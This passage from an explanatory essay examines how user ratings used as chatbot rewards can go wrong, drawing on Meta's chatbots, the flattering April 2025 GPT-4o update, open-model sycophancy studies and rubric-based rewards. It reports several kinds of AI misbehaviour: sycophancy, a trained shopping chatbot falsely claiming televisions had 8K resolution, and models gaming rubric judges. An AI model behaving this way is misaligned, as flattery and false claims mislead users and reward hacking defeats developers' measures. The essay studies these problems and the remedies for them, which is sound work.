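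The team adopted a rule that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The evidence for this limit is thin. V11 and V14 exceeded it, with win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on user traffic, and both did very well with live users. Nie and colleagues say that the versions after V12 stayed within the limit, but V14 did not. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 percentage points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But with only one failure among eight versions, any rule that singles out V12 could do so by luck.

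V12's failure is also imperfect evidence against user signals in particular. Nie and colleagues cite it as one of their reasons for not training on those signals directly, but they don't say how much of V12's reward came from users' reactions and how much from annotators' comparisons. Both kinds of reward model can fail when a chatbot is trained too hard to maximize their scores.

The reward isn't always the source of a bad habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They attribute this to the conversations in the training prompts, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier messages. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might have concluded that users liked emojis.

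### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

That example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update and tested the ones with the best intelligence and safety results on a small number of users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

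The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and the impression of some experienced testers that something was slightly off. It says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

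Complaints began at once. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The A/B test had measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used ChatGPT. Flattery can improve all of these if people enjoy it. The test relied on much the same reactions as the reward, so, as with Meta's hearts, it couldn't reveal a fault that both shared.

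The version did well with test users but drew many complaints a few days later. Users may have liked it better on average even though a minority strongly disliked it, and praise that was pleasant at first may have become grating with repetition. After the full release, people could also compare conversations and discover that ChatGPT had called everybody's ideas brilliant. These are guesses, since OpenAI hasn't published the test results. Although user feedback was partly to blame for the update, it also deserves some credit for the rollback, because users' written complaints helped expose the problem within a weekend.

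### How far thumbs were to blame

A few days after the launch, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Employees also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

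OpenAI considers the thumbs reward only part of the cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says the thumbs reward "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

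An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. With one or two of the changes, the flattering answer still loses. With all three, it gains 1.2 points and wins, even though the primary reward hasn't changed. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. Removing any one of the three would have prevented it, so it makes little sense to call one of them the sole cause.

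In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't report what happened when it trained the same update without the thumbs reward. That comparison would settle whether the reward caused the sycophancy. Han and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing only the weight on hearts. The tone changed, but they didn't report a test for sycophancy.

The timing also counts against the thumbs reward as the whole explanation, because OpenAI added it in April and ChatGPT was already flattering people before then. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates.

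User preferences might have influenced those earlier versions in other ways, though. OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs ratings as part of how it ordinarily teaches its models, but its later one describes them as an additional reward. The two are hard to reconcile unless the company had previously used the ratings differently or less. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers. If so, users' liking for agreement could still have influenced the model with the thumbs reward switched off.

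### Sycophancy before any ratings

Later research on open models has strengthened the case that sycophancy has several sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Each model first learned to predict text, then trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

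The researchers gave every copy three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated. The third measured how much it protected users' self-image when giving advice, for instance by validating them or accepting a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Before preference training | After |
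|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. That training increased it in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and reduced it in four others. A larger increase came later, when OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in its final training stage. That stage rewards answers that an automatic check can verify and isn't meant to reward pleasing anyone.

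Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most consisted of example answers rather than preferences. They acknowledge that this can't prove those datasets caused the behaviour. They argue that developers, who select the examples, may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than users.

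One of the three tests, which counts changed answers, may be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how strongly a user's claim moves a model with how confident the model already was in its answer. If an objection lowers confidence by 10 percentage points, a model that was 55% sure will switch to the other answer and one that was 95% sure won't, although the objection moved them equally. Training after the first stage mostly changes how confident models are in their answers, so the drop in abandoned answers for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 doesn't necessarily mean that users' opinions influenced them less. The other two tests don't count changed answers, and they also show no consistent increase from preference training.

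This evidence makes it likely that GPT-4o was somewhat sycophantic before OpenAI used any thumbs, but it doesn't rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of the April change. The open models are far smaller than GPT-4o, and they learned from prepared pairs of answers, which avoid several of the problems with live reactions. Sycophancy in the original model also can't explain why the April version was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before. New example answers could have contributed, because each of these updates included further training on such answers, but so could the thumbs reward. The most defensible reading is that thumbs strengthened an existing tendency, though nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how much.

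### What OpenAI changed, and what users said

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was working to measure whether answers proved useful over time, beyond whether people liked them in the moment. It gave no details of the new method. It said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. HH had done well on daily returns, so that measure had already failed once to tell usefulness from flattery.

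GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, validated users less often. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that the model cut sycophantic responses by more than two thirds compared with earlier versions. A developer can evidently reduce sycophancy a great deal, but the reduction doesn't show which factor had caused the sycophancy.

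Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had learned to distrust one measure of what users liked, but its business still depended on how many people used ChatGPT each day.

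OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and withdrew it for good in February 2026. By then, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users, and a support group had collected about 300 reports of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These lawsuits and reports don't prove that the model caused the harm, and few can be about the April update alone, because it was live for only a few days.

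Other people defended GPT-4o to the end. One man told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was "evil", according to The Decoder. Users like him still wanted the model after having months to reconsider, so their approval is more than a hasty thumbs-up. But people may approve just as firmly, and for just as long, of a chatbot that has drawn them into a delusion.

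## Which changes make ratings a safer guide?

Some problems with ratings come from the question itself, and others from when it appears, who answers it, or how developers use the answers. Developers can change any of these.

### Asking a better question

A thumbs-up combines accuracy, relevance and interest in one rating and doesn't give the reason for it. Developers could ask about each quality separately, or ask people to explain their choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried both with paid annotators. Three to five annotators read two answers to each prompt. They rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, chose the better one, indicated how much better it was, and explained why.

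All these judgements concerned the same answers, so the researchers could compare the judgements fairly as training data. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
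| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons | 93.7 |
| Written reasons, followed by the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, with the same type of model | 90.0 |

Asking about five attributes didn't produce a better reward model on RewardBench than asking about helpfulness alone. But RewardBench tests overall choices, which favours an overall rating, and the five-attribute model did slightly better on the hardest conversational comparisons (85.5 against 84.2). Separate scores also let a developer see whether a new version has become more correct or just wordier, though the developer still has to decide how much each attribute should count. The experiment didn't include ratings of interest or relevance.

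The written reasons made the reward model worse. The researchers suspect that a model learns more effectively when it works out by itself why one answer is better, instead of imitating people's explanations. They had only about 6,600 pairs, with free-form reasons, and warn that more structured reasons might give a different result. People who maintain a chatbot can still use reasons to find out what to fix.

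Ratings and comparisons worked best together, probably because they carry different information. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Agreement between annotators was only moderate at first, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The team raised it to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs without a clear winner. A product could collect both ratings and comparisons from its users, but it would have more trouble copying this quality control, because an answer in a real conversation usually gets one judgement at most.

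### Asking later

No question, however well worded, can draw out a fact that the user hasn't learned yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings after people know how things turned out. In simplified form, their argument compares two ways of valuing an answer:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_{s} b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as "the fare is refundable", and $U(s)$ is what the user gains in that state by acting on the answer. $b(s)$ is the user's probability for $s$ after reading the answer, and $P(s)$ is the probability from a source that the answer can't influence.

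Suppose a refund is worth 4 points to the user and a rejected claim loses them 1 point in wasted effort. A cheerful answer convinces the user that the claim has a 90% chance, so $V_{\text{now}}$ is $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 1 = 3.5$. If the real chance is 10%, $V_{\text{later}}$ is $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.5$. An honest answer that persuades the user not to bother is worth 0 both now and later. An immediate rating therefore favours the cheerful answer, while a later one favours the honest answer. A chatbot can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ just by changing what the user believes.

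Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice for the sake of a rating would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences. In their main setting, a chatbot advised a shopper on three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the shopper couldn't. A language model played the shopper, decided what to buy, and then judged which of two chatbots had given better service. It judged either straight away or after learning whether the product had the feature it needed. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

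When a model was trained on immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction and benefit rose together when the training used feedback given in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. They measured benefit as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

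| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how A/B tests can mislead. A company that compared these chatbots by immediate ratings would have found them about equally good, although one usually left its customers with something they wanted to return. Because the same participants gave both ratings, this is also some of the best evidence that people's ratings can change sharply once they learn a fact.

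The participants, however, were pretending to need particular features, and they chose from a few set questions with prepared replies. Consequences are also easy to simulate in a shop, because the table of features shows whether an answer was true. No such table exists for a question like whether to skip a sister's wedding. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. But the rating can still be wrong. If the simulator wrongly treats a fare as refundable, it will reward chatbots for making the same mistake.

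The method may also leave a loophole. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. A chatbot could therefore talk people out of a good purchase without getting a lower rating for it, much as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot talked people out of travelling. The average benefit of 0.43 suggests this wasn't the main thing the chatbot learned, but a developer would need to watch for it.

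Follow-up surveys don't need the simulator. A railway's app could ask users a month later whether their refund had arrived. This suits questions with a clear outcome and a known delay. But many users won't reply, and those whose claims failed may be more willing to reply than those who got their money. Asking later can therefore reduce the error from users not yet knowing the outcome, but increase the error from users not replying.

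### Asking a random sample

The usual statistical correction for missing people is inverse-probability weighting. It gives more weight to ratings from groups that rarely rate. The estimated share of satisfied users is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i\,F_i}{s_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers. $R_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ got a rating and 0 if not, $F_i$ is 1 if the rating was positive, and $s_i$ is the probability that such an answer gets rated.

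Suppose a chatbot gives 8,000 answers about recipes and 2,000 about refunds. Users rate 1% of the recipe answers, which makes 80 ratings, 72 of them positive. They rate 10% of the refund answers, which makes 200 ratings, 80 of them positive. The raw approval rate is 152 out of 280, or 54%. With weighting, each recipe rating stands for 100 answers and each refund rating for 10, so the estimate is

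$$\hat q = \frac{72/0.01 + 80/0.1}{10{,}000} = \frac{7{,}200 + 800}{10{,}000} = 80\%.$$

The raw figure was too low because complaints about refunds dominated the ratings. With the correction, however, one accidental click on a recipe moves the estimate by a whole percentage point. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, notes that the method's results depend heavily on accurate values of $s_i$ and that the weights add a lot of random variation. A common response is to cap the weights. In this example, capping them at 50 and dividing by the total weight lowers the estimate to 73%. The capped estimate is steadier but biased downward.

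The calculation also assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate answers on the same topic. Morandi and Viswanathan start with this assumption and then relax it. The change is justified because weighting by topic corrected only a small part of the error in their simulation.

Ratings are a safer guide when the chatbot asks for them at random, because the developer rather than the user then chooses which answers get a question. Suppose it asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether an answer helped, 600 reply, and 420 of those say yes. If everyone who ignored the question was dissatisfied, 42% of the 1,000 were satisfied. If everyone who ignored it was satisfied, the figure is 82%. Apart from sampling error, the true share must lie between the two. That range is wide, but it narrows as more people reply. When users rate only 0.6% of answers, as in the Cider Chat study,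 the range spans more than 99 percentage points.

A random survey can also make ordinary clicks easier to interpret. In the earlier example, the clicks on answer A were consistent with either 70% or 20% of readers being satisfied. A survey of a few hundred readers would distinguish between the two if most of them replied, and would show how readily satisfied and dissatisfied readers click. The developer would have to repeat the survey for new versions, because a chatbot that learns to say goodbye warmly changes who clicks.

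Developers can also correct for style. Nie and colleagues counted features such as length, formatting and emojis in preferred and rejected replies, to find those that a reward model might reward in place of quality. They also removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis. Han and colleagues made sure that their heart predictor's scores had little correlation with length. But such checks cover only the features that developers think to count, and the chatbot trained with the heart predictor still learned to say "bye".

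All of these corrections make ratings a more accurate measure of which answers users like. But if most users like flattery, even a perfectly weighted sample will reflect that, and a model trained on it will learn to flatter.

### A floor instead of a sum

Companies often protect other qualities by adding several rewards together, each with its own weight. A high enough score on one reward can then make up for a low score on another. In an appendix, Han and colleagues suggest instead optimising for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this would allow a "bye" when the user is ready to leave and prevent it elsewhere, but they didn't test it.

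Let $h$ be an answer's helpfulness and $\ell$ its predicted chance of a heart, both between 0 and 1, with invented weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{sum}} = 0.7h + 0.3\ell, \qquad r_{\text{floor}} = \begin{cases} 0.7h + 0.3\ell & \text{if } h \ge 0.6 \\ 0.7h & \text{if } h < 0.6 \end{cases}$$

One reply to the refund question explains the rule plainly, and another wishes the user a wonderful day and leaves out most of the rule.

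| Reply | $h$ | $\ell$ | Weighted sum | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Warm farewell | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The weighted sum ranks the farewell first, and the floor on helpfulness reverses the order. Lowering the weight on hearts would also have reversed it here, but an even more charming or less helpful reply could still rank first in another conversation. With the floor, no number of hearts can make up for a reply that isn't helpful enough.

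The floor has much less effect on answers that are already acceptable. A charming reply with $h = 0.62$ and $\ell = 0.9$ scores 0.70, while an excellent plain one with $h = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.1$ scores 0.66. A chatbot trained this way could become less helpful until its answers stay just above the floor. A developer can avoid this by letting hearts decide only between answers that are about equally helpful, which loses some hearts but never much helpfulness.

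Setting the floor is also harder than the example suggests, because scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no fixed meaning. One of the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. In Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores. A single floor would mostly have blocked hearts in long conversations, however good the replies were. A developer could instead require each answer to score at least as high as the original model's answer to the same prompt. A reward model trained on ratings would also work, since a 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt.

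The helpfulness floor screens out only faults that lower the helpfulness score. A false answer that convinces the annotators will still pass, just as some harmful replies passed the filter in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

### Written criteria and checkable answers

A more thorough change is to make something other than anyone's overall impression the main reward. Automatic checks already do this in mathematics and programming. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extend the idea to questions without a single checkable answer. They use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to one particular question should meet. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

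$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, avoiding a known pitfall 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the refund question might have four criteria: the answer states that the fare isn't refundable (1.0), avoids promising money back (0.9), mentions that the ticket is valid on the next train (0.7), and is friendly (0.3). The cheerful false answer is only friendly, so it gets $0.3/2.9$, or 0.10. A curt but correct answer that meets the other three criteria gets 0.90.

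Researchers had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. They then used a judge's scores to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The best version came from a judge that read the rubric but gave one overall score, without fixed weights for the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, this model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is a more independent test of the method, because HealthBench also marks answers against criteria.

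A further experiment on 1,000 of the HealthBench conversations helps to explain where the gain came from.

| What the judge had when it scored answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

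A reference answer and a list of criteria each added about 8 points alone, and 12 together. So a good part of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a right answer looks like. The exact weights seem to matter little, since removing the importance labels didn't lower the score.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic list for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than the tailored rubrics because it left out what each question required. A "not relevant" button has the same weakness, as it doesn't record what would have been relevant.

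Rubrics don't remove over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its original version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when judges of the same class compared the answers without the rubric. The model had learned to meet the listed criteria, but its answers had become less precise, relevant or concise, and the rubric didn't penalise those flaws. Better judges reduced the problem without eliminating it. Judges can also be biased. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge and reliably got models to exploit them.

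Several remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. To detect reward hacking, it also has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, that is a sign of reward hacking, because a difference in generosity alone would keep the two sets of scores a constant distance apart. The test can still miss a weakness that both judges share, such as a bias toward confident prose.

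Combining checkable answers with rubrics can also help. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that rewarded correct answers to closed problems and used rubrics to reward answers to open-ended questions. The combination produced better results than either reward alone.

Rubrics based on reference answers seem the most promising change for factual questions, because the reward no longer depends on whether a reader can spot an error. Whoever supplies the reference answers becomes responsible for accuracy, and a reference that misstates the fare rules will teach the chatbot to misstate them. Rubrics are a poor fit for entertainment, though, because nobody can list in advance what will make a particular user laugh. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

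### Ratings as an alarm

A developer can also use ratings to monitor the product instead of including them in the reward. Suppose after an update users press "not relevant" on 500 of 100,000 answers about refunds, compared with 200 of 100,000 before. If users click independently, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 50, so something has probably changed. The developer doesn't need to know what share of dissatisfied users click, as long as that share has stayed roughly the same. If it hasn't, somebody may spend an afternoon reading conversations because of a false alarm, whereas the same mistake in a reward would have changed the chatbot.

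Complaints are better than praise for alerting developers to problems, because they were more informative in the BlenderBot data. Developers also don't have to respond to every complaint in the same way. Before deciding on a fix, they can find out whether users meant that an answer was wrong, tactless or already familiar.

The heart predictor that Han and colleagues recommend as one of several release checks works similarly. If a company uses it only to block new versions, it puts little pressure on the chatbot to seek hearts. But if the company builds many versions and releases the one with the best ratings, it is again optimising for ratings, only more slowly. OpenAI did this to some extent when it chose the flattering GPT-4o candidate. A safer rule would let bad ratings stop a release but would not let good ones outweigh a tester's doubts. It would also treat an unexplained jump in hearts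 as a reason to read the replies.

Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team use predicted user signals only to help pick which replies the chatbot learns to imitate, and the best reply to each prompt must also pass a minimum score. This limits the influence of ratings, because the chatbot can only imitate the best of a few replies that existing models produce. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps adjusting the chatbot towards whatever scores highest. If replies with farewells scored higher, the chatbot would still learn to say goodbye more often, but the effect would be weaker than with reinforcement learning.

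In July 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta hoped to extend training on user signals to long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust, with stronger constraints against reward hacking. By March 2026, Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, had rejected such signals as a direct reward. The teams worked on different products, so this may not be a change of company policy. Long-term usefulness, which OpenAI also wants to measure, is closer to what users want than a heart reaction is. But retention is a doubtful measure of usefulness, as OpenAI's experience with users' daily returns suggests.
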